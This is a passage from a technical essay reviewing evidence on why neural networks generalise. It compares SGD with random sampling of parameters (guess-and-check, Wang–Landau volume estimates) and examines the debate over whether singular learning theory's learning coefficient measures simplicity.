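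The other half of the comparison is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the function, given that it fits the training data. Mingard and colleagues estimated it using a result about very wide networks. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines the covariances. At infinite width, one can therefore work out the posterior over outputs without drawing any weights. For squared-error loss, they sampled outputs from this posterior and took the signs as labels. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they needed a further approximation.

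The two probabilities correlated closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images, film reviews and an ionosphere dataset. Among functions that fit the training data, posterior probability varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD nearly always found functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the parameter–function map is the main source of generalisation, and that optimiser, batch size and learning rate have only second-order effects.

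A second-order difference on that scale can still change accuracy a lot. Suppose a function with 98% test accuracy has a posterior probability of 0.1, and the remaining probability goes to functions that average 80%. Random sampling then averages 82%, while SGD averages 94% if it finds the good function 80% of the time. The good function's two probabilities differ only by a factor of eight, which is barely visible on a plot that covers hundreds of orders of magnitude.

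The infinite-width approximation is another weakness. Mingard and colleagues used fairly wide networks to keep it accurate, but they mention that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian learning when they sampled finite-width networks.

### Guess and check

In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues sampled finite networks directly, using a procedure they called "guess and check". They reported that randomly sampled networks and networks trained with SGD had similar test accuracy when their normalised loss was the same, and concluded that the implicit bias of SGD is secondary. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced this result to how Chiang's group had initialised SGD.

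Chiang's group drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which produces very large outputs. If the correct class's output exceeds the other's by 20, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is about 2×10⁻⁹, compared with 0.475 for a lead of 0.1. So once the network gets every training example right, its gradients almost vanish and SGD effectively stops, even if some examples lie very close to the boundary between the classes. Kaiming initialisation, the standard method, scales the starting weights in each layer to avoid this.

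The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies all the outputs by that number, so the predicted class stays the same.

Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, using LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 handwritten digits, all 0s or 7s. With weights between −1 and 1, average accuracy on test images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With proper initialisation, SGD reached 96.3% and guess and check did not change, so the guess-and-check networks made more than four times as many errors as the SGD networks.

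One could object that guess and check accepts any network without training errors, while SGD keeps lowering the loss after its last error. Volume might still explain SGD's results if random networks with an equally low loss had equally high test accuracy. Chiang's group therefore compared networks at the same loss. Peleg and Hein found that properly initialised SGD reaches normalised losses so low that random sampling almost never matches them. But after a single pass through the data, SGD's losses were similar to those of the random networks, and its test accuracy at a given loss was still higher.

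They also took random networks that already fitted the data and trained them further with SGD. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, and the results were no different from networks that SGD trained from ordinary starting points. Networks as good as SGD's must therefore occupy only a small part of the volume that fits these 16 examples.

The dispute over normalisation concerns networks of different widths. Some normalisation is necessary because scaling up the weights of a perfectly fitting ReLU network pushes its cross-entropy loss towards zero without changing any predictions. Chiang's group divided the outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of each layer's squared weights). This norm depends on width even when the function does not. For example, a layer that copies 16 inputs has a norm of 4, and one that copies 64 has a norm of 8.

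Peleg and Hein instead divided the network's output by the steepest slope with respect to the input that they found at any training or test image, which gives a rough estimate of the distance to the class boundary. Random networks at a given loss appear to generalise better as they get wider under Chiang's normalisation, but worse under Peleg and Hein's. Because the conclusion depends on this choice, Peleg and Hein based their main claims on the average accuracy of all networks that fit the training data, which needs no normalisation.

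On that measure, increasing width improved SGD but barely changed guess and check. This held in LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with up to 32 examples from MNIST and up to 24 from CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fits the data also stayed the same as width increased. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and it either worsened SGD or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

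### Estimating volumes without waiting for lucky draws

A method that Wang and Landau introduced in physics in 2001 makes it possible to study larger datasets. Suppose every weight is either +1 or −1, so the volume of a region is the number of networks in it. We sort the networks into bins by training accuracy and test accuracy, and want to know the number g in each bin. The method uses a random walk that changes a few weights at a time. If the walk sampled all networks with equal probability, it would almost never reach the rare bins with perfect training accuracy.

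If we knew g, we could correct for this by accepting a move from one bin to another with probability

min(1, g(old bin)/g(new bin)).

Suppose bin A holds 1,000 networks and bin B holds one, and each step of the walk proposes any of the 1,001 with equal probability. From A, the walk proposes the network in B once in 1,001 steps and always accepts it. From B, it nearly always proposes a network in A but accepts only one such proposal in 1,000. The walk therefore spends equal time in both bins.

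Since g is unknown, the method estimates it during the walk. It starts with g = 1 for every bin. After each step, it multiplies the estimate for the current bin by a factor f, initially about 2.7, which makes the walk less likely to return there. The estimates for large bins grow faster until the walk visits all bins about equally often. The method then replaces f with its square root and starts a new count of visits. It repeats this until f is very close to 1, when the estimates are proportional to the true values of g. The walk uses test accuracy only to sort networks into bins, and the estimate of g corrects for the extra time the walk spends in rare bins.

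Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, applied this idea to ordinary networks with continuous weights. In physics, entropy is the logarithm of a volume, so a high-entropy state occupies a lot of parameter space. For their smallest networks, they changed one weight at a time. For larger ones, they moved all the weights at once with a molecular dynamics version, which treats the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as their energy. They also tuned SGD's learning rate and batch size. Then, at each level of training loss, they compared the test performance that takes up the most volume with the average test performance of SGD runs at the same loss.

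| Task | Parameters | Training examples | High-entropy networks compared with trained ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points on two spirals | 116 in the smallest network | 40 | better in all eight experiments |
| Predicting house prices | 6,661 | 730 | lower test loss |
| MNIST digits | 362 | 250 | about 76% accuracy against 68% |
| Deer or frog (CIFAR-10) | 43,604 | 2,500 | higher accuracy |
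| Predicting a property of polymers | 38,501 | about 450 | slightly better or equal |
| Regression on a spiral pattern | 1,051 to 1,005,001 | 250 | better, except in the widest network |

(In the polymer task, they kept a pretrained language model fixed and trained only a small network on top of it. In the last task they compared with the Adam optimiser, because SGD did much worse.)

So in most of these experiments random sampling did better than SGD, the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result. Ge Zhang had reported similar evidence earlier, in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022). High-entropy networks did very well on the two-spiral task, and their accuracy rose with depth, whereas Peleg and Hein's random networks got worse with depth.

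Yang and colleagues checked the MNIST result with an ordinary molecular simulation at low temperature, which does not depend on an estimate of g. Test accuracy slowly rose towards 76%. It also rose when they counted only moments with a training loss between 0.04 and 0.041, so the improvement did not come just from a better fit to the training data. This is good evidence that networks with higher test accuracy occupy the larger volume in this small model.

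It is less clear that the comparison with SGD is fair. In the simulation, Yang and colleagues kept every weight within a fixed range. If SGD's weights could grow beyond that range, SGD could have reached the same training loss partly by scaling up the network's outputs, while leaving examples closer to the class boundary. Guess-and-check experiments need normalisation for the same reason. However, Yang and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the range did not qualitatively change their results.

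The advantage of random sampling also shrank as networks got wider. It disappeared at a width of 1,000 in the spiral regression task and had almost disappeared at a width of 100 in the house-price task. The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), still reports a larger advantage for narrower networks. Peleg and Hein likewise found that gradient training improves relative to random sampling as width increases, although the two groups disagree about which method is better.

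### Binary networks with up to 600 examples

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the two groups disagree because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues mostly used hundreds. Pakman and colleagues therefore tested the same networks with 30, 300 and 600 examples, on all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

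Every weight in their networks was +1 or −1. The base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider version had twice as many hidden units and 151,862 weights. To speed up the Wang–Landau method, they ran several walks in parallel, each covering its own range of accuracies, and let walks with overlapping ranges exchange networks. They covered only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell in a window ten percentage points wide around the peak. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours.

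For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which keeps a real-valued copy of each weight for the gradient steps but uses only its sign to compute the output. They used full-batch gradient descent (GD), which computes each step from the whole training set, and SGD with small batches. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, in the order random sampling / GD / SGD. The figure for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors.

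| Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
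| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient training was better in every case, but its average lead fell from 25 percentage points with 30 examples to 12 with 300 and just under 10 with 600. All 12 gaps narrowed between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, eight narrowed and four widened. Some of the later changes may be noise, since SGD's accuracy varied by as much as 10 points from run to run.

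Pakman and colleagues also found that the distribution of test accuracy among random networks became more sharply peaked as the dataset grew. They conclude that optimisation matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Volume accounts for a good deal of GD's accuracy on the larger dataset. With 600 MNIST examples, random sampling in the base network beats the 10% expected from guessing by 65 points, compared with 78.5 for GD. With 30 examples, the margins are 18.5 and 48.7 points.

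But gradient training still has a considerable advantage. In all six rows, random sampling with 600 examples does worse than either form of gradient training with 300, so switching to gradient training helps more than doubling the data. On MNIST, whether GD's advantage shrinks with more data depends on how we measure it. The gap in percentage points shrinks, but such gaps tend to shrink when both methods improve, because neither can exceed 100%. The ratio of error rates rises in all three MNIST networks. In the base network, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as GD when both use 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when both use 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls, from 1.7 to 1.4 in the base network.

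The table is also evidence against the idea that gradient training is better because of the randomness of small batches. GD, which has no such randomness, did at least as well as SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

Dataset size alone cannot explain why the earlier results differ. Yang and colleagues found random sampling ahead by eight points with 250 MNIST images, while Pakman and colleagues found it behind by 6.5 to 16.6 points with 300. But Yang's network had only 362 parameters, or about 1.4 per training example, while Pakman's base network had about 250 per example.

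The ratio of parameters to examples would fit most of the evidence, since adding data lowers it and widening the network raises it. In Yang's experiments, random sampling had a clear advantage with 17 parameters per example in the deer-and-frog task and almost none with 45 in the widest house-price network. But the ratio at which the advantage disappears varies by task. In the spiral regression task, it disappeared only in the widest network, with about 4,000 parameters per example. Pakman's results on width are mixed, since SGD's lead over random sampling was larger in the wider network than in the base network in five of six comparisons, but GD's lead was larger in only three.

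All these networks are tiny by current standards, and no training set had more than 2,500 examples. Extrapolating to large models is risky because they have both far more data, which seems to favour random sampling, and far greater width, which seems to favour gradient training. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate basic geometric effects, not to model large-scale training. They also see large volume as a consequence of a preference for simple functions rather than as a fundamental explanation.

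### Equal accuracy does not mean equal functions

Even if the gap in accuracy closed, SGD and random sampling might still find different solutions. Two networks that each get 90% of 10,000 test images right could make the same 1,000 mistakes, or they could make entirely different ones and disagree on 2,000 images. Average accuracy over many networks is even less informative. If half the random networks had perfect test accuracy and the other half had 50%, while SGD always found a function with 75%, both methods would average 75% but never find the same function.

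Of these experiments, only those of Mingard and colleagues compare individual functions, and they rely on the infinite-width approximation. They also treat two functions as identical if they agree on the test set, although the functions could differ on other inputs. The experiments of Peleg and Hein, Yang and Pakman compare only accuracy or loss. When SGD does better than random sampling in these comparisons, that shows it has a bias of its own, but if the two did equally well, SGD could still have one.

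### Is the larger minimum the better one?

Fan and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis by measuring the local volumes of solutions that training finds. They wanted to know why training on a small dataset never produces the better networks that come from training on a large one, even though those networks also fit the small dataset. The volume hypothesis suggests that the better networks occupy too little of parameter space for training on the small dataset to find them.

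They trained networks on subsets of different sizes and measured all the local volumes using the training loss on one subset at a time. As with 60 MNIST digits, the network trained on exactly that subset had a larger volume than any network trained on more data. This held at every dataset size they tried, and also on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. So when they added data, the previously largest minimum shrank or disappeared, and training moved to one that had been relatively small.

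The greatest distance the weights could move in a random direction before the loss reached the cutoff was proportional to D^α, where D is the number of training examples. For a fully connected network on MNIST, α was about −0.18, so each tenfold increase in data shortened the distance by about a third. Because that network has about 235,000 parameters, its estimated volume fell by about 43,000 orders of magnitude with each tenfold increase. The exponent ranged from −0.09 for a convolutional network on MNIST to −0.37 for a fully connected one on Fashion-MNIST. Lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the exponent for the fully connected network on MNIST from −0.18 to −0.26.

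Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that training finds large minima, and as evidence against the claim that larger minima generalise better. The second conclusion follows directly from their measurements, at least for minima that come from different amounts of data. The first is weaker, because training on 60 digits gives the optimiser no information about the other 59,940. We would therefore not expect it to find the solution that fits all of them, whatever role volume plays. Fan and colleagues also cite Peleg and Hein as confirming that random guessing generalises about as well as gradient descent, but Peleg and Hein found that properly initialised SGD does much better.

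When the dataset stays the same, minima with larger volumes tend to have higher test accuracy. Training with smaller batches led to larger volumes and higher accuracy. So did sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of gradient descent that lowers the highest loss in a neighbourhood of the current parameters instead of the loss at a single point. Among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the relationship between volume and accuracy was noisy and varied with the task and the amount of data. Local volume can therefore help to compare optimisers on one dataset.

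Training did not always find the largest minimum. On modular addition and on a "Swiss roll" task, in which the network classifies points on a spiral, networks trained on larger subsets sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on even more data, with both volumes measured on the same subset. This is compatible with the volume hypothesis if there are many such small minima.

The difference between local and total volume may also explain an apparent conflict between findings on grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. In Fan and colleagues' runs on modular addition, local volume shrank during grokking. But *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by members of Yang's group, reports that high-entropy networks have an even greater advantage over trained ones in tasks with grokking than in the group's earlier experiments. It compares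 gradient descent, which gets stuck in solutions that do not generalise, to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass. Both findings could be right if solutions that generalise each have a small local volume but are numerous enough to fill more of parameter space in total than those that do not.

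## Whether a low learning coefficient means a simple function

Random networks that fit a few hundred images do far better than chance on new ones, so solutions that generalise must fill a good part of the available volume. But neither volume nor the learning coefficient λ explains by itself why the favoured function suits the data. Advocates of singular learning theory have often answered that a low λ means a simple function. Jesse Hoogland, one of the theory's early popularisers, summarised the idea in a chain quoted in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*: "Complex Singularities ⟺ Fewer Parameters ⟺ Simpler Functions ⟺ Better Generalization". Skalse mainly objects to the link between fewer effective parameters and simpler functions.

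### The argument

Skalse argues in four steps:

1. To understand how a learner generalises, we must understand its inductive bias, that is, which functions it prefers among those that fit the data.
2. In a Bayesian learner, the prior over parameters and the parameter–function map determine this bias.
3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both.
4. It therefore cannot explain generalisation.

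The second step is hard to dispute. A function's prior probability is the total prior probability of all the parameter settings that compute it. Data then change its share of the probability only through how well it fits them compared with other functions.

The third step is less secure. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter–function map, so the theory takes the map into account. He found it odd that Skalse chose an awkward map for his counterexample and then blamed the theory for the map's effect on λ.

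Forré is right about λ. But Watanabe's theorems hold for every map that meets their conditions, including maps that make terrible learners, so the theorems alone don't show that neural networks have a good map. This weaker version of step 3 is true, but it supports only a weaker conclusion, because someone who calculated λ for real networks on real data would be using the map and might explain a good deal. Murfet proposed a programme of this kind. The expected loss of a random draw from the posterior is L₀ + (λ+ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν is the singular fluctuation, so the question becomes why L₀, λ and ν are all low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction is relevant and non-trivial, but thinks that studying the parameter–function map directly gets closer to an answer.

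Skalse also calls the theory's result on generalisation a "Bayesian sleight of hand", because he reads it as promising good performance on average over the learner's own prior. The average in E[Gₙ] ≈ λ/n is instead over datasets drawn from one fixed true distribution, and the result holds for any true distribution the model can represent, even one the prior makes very unlikely. The prior mainly affects how many examples are needed before λ/n becomes accurate.

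### The polynomial with fifteen parameters

Skalse's counterexample is a learner that fits polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Skalse's example has a single training point, (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and he considers the constant function the best guess intuitively. He claims that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. If so, the learner should prefer x⁴, the most complicated of the five.

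In the example Skalse first published, θ₁ was the constant term and a product of five parameters multiplied x⁴. A commenter pointed out that this made the constant function the most degenerate solution, and Skalse swapped the parameters. Some of the replies still quote the original version.

When all the data are at x = 1, the claim about λ is wrong in both versions. The loss then depends only on f(1), which is the sum of the five coefficients. Because θ₁ is a term by itself in this sum, the error f(1) − 1 can replace it as a coordinate. The excess loss is proportional to the square of this error and does not depend on the other fourteen coordinates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every parameter setting that fits the data.

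Suppose instead that the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, and that the prior extends beyond 1 in both directions. The excess loss then behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient. Each contributes 1/2 to λ, whether the coefficient is a single parameter or a product, so λ = 5/2 both when the true function is x⁴ and when it is the constant 1. Only the multiplicity, m, differs. When the true value of a product of k parameters is zero, the product adds k − 1 to m, because k sets of solutions cross where all k parameters are zero. In the corrected version, m is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the free energy is lower by 4·log log n when x⁴ is the true function, or about 9 nats at 10,000 examples. In the original version, the free energy is lower when the constant is the true function.

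The mistake comes from counting directions. Skalse writes that when two one-dimensional valleys cross, the effective dimension at the crossing drops by two. But in the earlier example w₁²w₂², λ is 1/2 everywhere on the axes, including the crossing, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the volume of low-loss parameters.

The learner still has the bias that Skalse describes. If every parameter has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, a coefficient that is the product of many factors is usually close to zero.

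| Factors in the coefficient | Corrected version | Original version | Chance that its size exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x⁴ | constant | 50% |
| 2 | x³ | x | 15% |
| 3 | x² | x² | 3.3% |
| 4 | x | x³ | 0.56% |
| 5 | constant | x⁴ | 0.075% |

After seeing the point (1, 1) with negligible noise, the corrected learner's average prediction at x = 0 is at most about 0.03. The original learner's average prediction is between 0.59 and 0.75, much closer to the constant function's value of 1. The two learners have the same number of parameters, the same prior over them and the same λ at every solution, so their predictions must differ because they map parameters to functions differently.

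The chances also depend on the prior. If the parameters range from −2 to 2, products are no longer so small, and the chances in the first and last rows become 75% and 40%. So the example supports the first two steps of Skalse's argument, even though the argument's claim about λ is false.

### A model in which λ does favour the complicated function

A different model makes his intended point. It has one parameter, s:

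f(x) = (1 − s) + s·x⁴ + s(1 − s)³.

At s = 0 this is the constant 1, and at s = 1 it is x⁴. Suppose that every input is 1 and the right answer is 1, with noise of variance 1. Since f(1) = 1 + s(1 − s)³, the excess loss is

K(s) = ½·s²(1 − s)⁶.

Both functions have zero excess loss. Near the constant, K grows like s², so the local learning coefficient is 1/2. Near x⁴, K grows like (1 − s)⁶, so the coefficient is 1/6. Under a uniform prior on a range that includes both, x⁴ has about 18 times the constant's posterior weight after 10,000 examples and 83 times after a million.

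This is consistent with Watanabe's theorem, which guarantees a small error only on new data from the same distribution. Every new input will also be 1, where the two functions agree. At x = 0 they give 1 and 0 respectively, but the theorem does not cover inputs outside the distribution.

Now swap the two functions:

g(x) = (1 − s)·x⁴ + s + s(1 − s)³.

At x = 1, g and f are equal for every s, so the loss landscape is the same, but the solution with λ = 1/6 is now the constant. The landscape alone therefore can't show whether the preferred function is the simple one. Hoogland had suggested in the discussion that the landscape might already contain everything we want to know about the parameter–function map. Skalse at first agreed for infinite data, then corrected himself, saying that even then the landscape doesn't determine the map, except in special cases such as noiseless two-class classification.

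A bad preference can increase loss on the training distribution. Suppose one input in 10,000 is 0 and the right answer is always 1. The constant is now the only correct function, but in the first model x⁴ keeps more posterior weight until there are roughly 75,000 examples, seven or eight of them at x = 0. The average loss is small because the learner is wrong only on rare inputs. In general, if constant terms are negligible, the posterior can favour a worse solution only while its extra loss per example is below Δλ·log n/n, where Δλ is the difference between the two solutions' learning coefficients. With Δλ = 1/3 and 1,000 examples, this limit is 0.0023 nats. With Δλ = 1,000 and 10,000 examples, it is 0.92 nats, which is more than the loss from giving each class a probability of one half in a two-class problem. In a large network with a badly chosen map, a preference for low λ could therefore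 increase the loss substantially.

### Why networks may be different

Defenders of the theory mostly replied that the polynomial is an unfair example. Hoogland distinguished generic symmetries, which the architecture provides at every parameter setting, from local ones, which appear only at some. He argued that the polynomial has the same symmetries at every setting, because one factor in a product can grow while another shrinks, as with θ₂ and θ₃. This is not quite true, since the curve θ₂θ₃ = c becomes two crossing lines when c = 0, which is why the multiplicities differ. But such crossings do not change λ here, so he is right that the example lacks the kind of degeneracy that matters most.

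His example of a local symmetry is a ReLU network with one input, which computes a line with bends in it. If the pieces on either side of a bend have the same slope, the bend disappears, and the parameters that set its position can vary without changing any output.

Suppose one neuron computes a·max(0, x − b), where b must stay well inside the range of the inputs. If the true function has a bend there, an error in either a or b raises the loss, and the neuron adds 1 to λ. If the true function is straight, the loss depends on a² times a positive factor, and the neuron adds only 1/2. λ is therefore lower by 1/2 for each neuron the network has beyond the number of bends in the true function.

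Another commenter applied the same reasoning to spare neurons. If a three-neuron network generated the data and we fit a four-neuron network to that data, the best solutions have a lower λ than they would if the true function needed all four neurons. So if networks with fewer neurons count as simple, data generated by simple networks are easier to learn.

Skalse asked whether this amounts to assuming that a network's inductive bias matches our own beliefs about the world. The commenter replied that the assumption is instead that smaller networks better match whatever produced the data. Skalse answered that the two assumptions are equivalent if one also accepts that networks give large weight to functions that small networks can compute, which he thinks is not hard to justify. They disagreed very little by the end. The mathematics can show that a wide network favours functions a narrower one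 could compute, but whether photographs or sentences come from such functions is an empirical question about the data.

In the exact results for both linear networks and the polygon network, functions with a low λ use less of the network's capacity. Skalse himself called the polynomial "definitely pathological" and wrote that a low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. He objects that the general theorems do not establish this correlation, so it has to be added as an assumption about networks.

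This disagreement was partly about how the theory had been presented to the public. Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to it titled *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, defended the title as ambiguous. He argued that when hardly anyone knew the theory, it was reasonable to get readers' attention first and explain the details later. Murfet conceded more. He had met people who believed the theory had explained why neural networks in particular generalise, and he accepted that some expository writing had not done enough to prevent this. He thought the theory's value for now lay in explaining phase transitions and the emergence of structure during training, and that this work might eventually help explain generalisation.

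### Short programs and cheap refinements

Skalse usually measures a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function on some fixed universal computer. Murfet pointed out that this differs from λ, which he reads as a measure of how hard refinement is. One can design a learner in which refinement is easy near a complicated function and hard near a simple one, as in the model with the parameter s. Murfet considers the two notions related, but only λ involves a search through parameter space.

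For this reason Skalse calls it a "type error" to describe a function as having a low λ. The same function can have a high λ in one architecture and a low one in another. Hoogland replied that Kolmogorov complexity is also relative, since a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. But we can put an interpreter for the old computer in front of every program, so changing computers raises a function's complexity by at most the interpreter's length, which is the same for all functions.

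The learning coefficient has no such guarantee. Replacing (1 − s)³ by (1 − s)^k in the model above lowers the learning coefficient of x⁴ to 1/(2k) and leaves that of the constant at 1/2. Hoogland made the "wild conjecture" that the coefficients in two model classes should agree up to a bounded correction. Skalse noted that any two classes satisfy this trivially, because the coefficient has a minimum and a maximum in each.

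Neural networks aren't simply biased towards functions with short programs either. Suppose we label every image with the first bit of a cryptographic hash of its pixels. The program is short, but the labels look random to any learner that has not broken the hash, so a network could memorise the training labels and still get only about half of new images right. Conversely, a commenter noted that a feed-forward network has trouble expressing some simple functions that need a loop. Explaining which functions networks tend to learn therefore requires a measure of complexity suited to networks.

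Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tried to connect the two notions through Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian learner that considers all programs and in effect gives short ones exponentially more weight. He proves a similar error bound for Bayesian learning over a network's parameters. Let w* be any setting of the parameters, and let C be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of parameter space in which the network's log probabilities stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input. For N examples, measuring loss in bits,

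learner's total loss ≤ total loss of w* + C + Nε.

The proof starts from the learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels, which is an average over parameter space. We keep only the part near w*, which has a share of 2^(−C). Every setting in this part assigns the labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* assigns them. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

If a good predictor has C = 1,000 bits at ε = 0.0001, the learner's total loss over a million examples exceeds that predictor's by at most 1,100 bits, or 0.0011 bits per example. Unlike Watanabe's theorem, the bound does not require inputs to be independent draws from one distribution, so it still holds if a network trained on outdoor photographs later sees indoor ones. However, ε must limit the largest discrepancy over all inputs, whereas the volume that defines λ depends on the average discrepancy over the training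 distribution.

In the model with the parameter s, over all inputs between 0 and 1, the largest difference from the constant grows in proportion to s, and the largest difference from x⁴ grows in proportion to 1 − s. Halving the tolerance therefore requires one more bit near either function. The advantage of x⁴ disappears, because it came entirely from the input x = 1.

The bound also gives the penalty, in bits, for a bad parameter–function map. When the parameters of Skalse's polynomial lie between −1 and 1, specifying the constant function 0.5 to within 0.01 in every coefficient takes about 12 more bits in the corrected version than in the original. The penalty does not grow with the number of examples, so it stops mattering after a few hundred. With 500,000 parameters, it could be far larger.

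Whether a prior over network weights resembles a prior over programs remains open. *Proof idea* sketches an early attempt to prove that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited computing resources. Bushnaq expects one direction to hold because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network, so induction over programs should do nearly as well as the network. He thinks the other direction is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because his definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over those behaves like one over programs. Even for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a general computer, he found the proof harder than expected, partly because the unused parameters must not disturb the computation,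 whatever their values.

### The bias of the parameter–function map

Skalse's own explanation of generalisation has two parts. The first is that randomly chosen network parameters compute a function f with probability very roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the function's complexity. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Ard Louis and others developed this idea from 2019 on. The second is that training resembles random sampling from the parameter settings that fit the data. In the experiments described above, this resemblance is only approximate.

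Even a single neuron shows this kind of bias. Consider a neuron with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and no constant term, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Its weights are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero. The neuron outputs 0 on all 128 possible inputs exactly when none of its weights is positive, which happens with probability 1/128. If a coin toss chose the output for each input, the probability of getting this function would be 2^(−128), or about 3 in 10³⁹.

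Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), contains the most detailed results for larger networks. He first studies a fully connected network with discrete weights, whose architecture corresponds exactly to logical formulas made of an OR of several ANDs. The natural measure of a function's complexity is then the length of its shortest such formula. Mingard shows that random weights exponentially favour functions with short formulas, and that the network can learn these functions but not those with long ones. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, strengthens this preference and considerably improves generalisation.

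Parity is also a clear case where simplicity for a network differs from program length. A line or two of code can compute the parity of seven bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Written as an OR of ANDs, the same function needs 64 terms with seven variables each, because no term can cover more than one of the 64 inputs with odd parity. Mingard discusses parity as a special case that generalises badly.

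He then varies the strength of the bias in ordinary networks on Boolean data. The probability of a function f is at most roughly 2^(−aK(f)), where a depends on the variance of the initial weights. In what physicists call the ordered regime, a = 1. A larger variance puts the network in a chaotic regime, where a falls below 1 and the network generalises poorly.

A small change in a matters because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each reaches the bound, their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1, every level of complexity gets the same total. With a = 0.9, functions of complexity 120 have about 1,000 times the total probability of functions of complexity 20, and with a = 0.5 the factor is 2⁵⁰. When a is below 1, a training set that would otherwise single out a simple function may leave most of the probability on complicated ones. At the extreme, an infinitely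 deep tanh network in the chaotic regime has a uniform prior over functions, so the training labels carry no information about the labels of other inputs.

The learning coefficient cannot explain this contrast in a Bayesian learner, because widening a Gaussian prior over the weights keeps its density positive everywhere and so changes no learning coefficient. The effect of the weight variance must come from free-energy terms that the asymptotic formula leaves out. This is the best evidence for Skalse's third step at the amounts of data used in these experiments.

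Mingard also reports that the functions of untrained networks follow Zipf's law, in which the probability of the r-th most likely function is proportional to 1/r. This fits the case a = 1, since a function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K if simpler functions come first. He proves that such a prior is necessary for efficient learning. If probability falls more slowly with rank, some generalisation error is unavoidable, and if it falls faster, the learner underfits many functions. But the law is not sufficient, because it would still hold if we shuffled the functions among the ranks at random, and the most likely functions would then be useless for real data.

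The effect of depth seems to depend on the model. *Why AI works* derives a formula for the distribution of functions in random layered machines and finds that the bias towards simple functions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Such a bias can arise when each layer merges some of the states it receives. A random map on 128 states reaches only about 81 of them on average, and repeated random maps eventually send every input to the same output. In the chaotic tanh network, by contrast, small differences grow from layer to layer, so in the limit of infinite depth even nearly identical inputs become separated.

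### The same bound holds for bad learners

A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* pointed out that any simple parameter–function map is biased against complicated functions, whether or not it belongs to a neural network. This objection applies to Skalse's explanation as much as to the one he rejects.

The argument comes from coding theory. Suppose that a random setting of the parameters computes f with probability P(f). Given a description of the map, we can work out these probabilities and assign short codes to likely functions, so that f needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The description of the map and the code together specify f, so their combined length cannot be much less than its Kolmogorov complexity:

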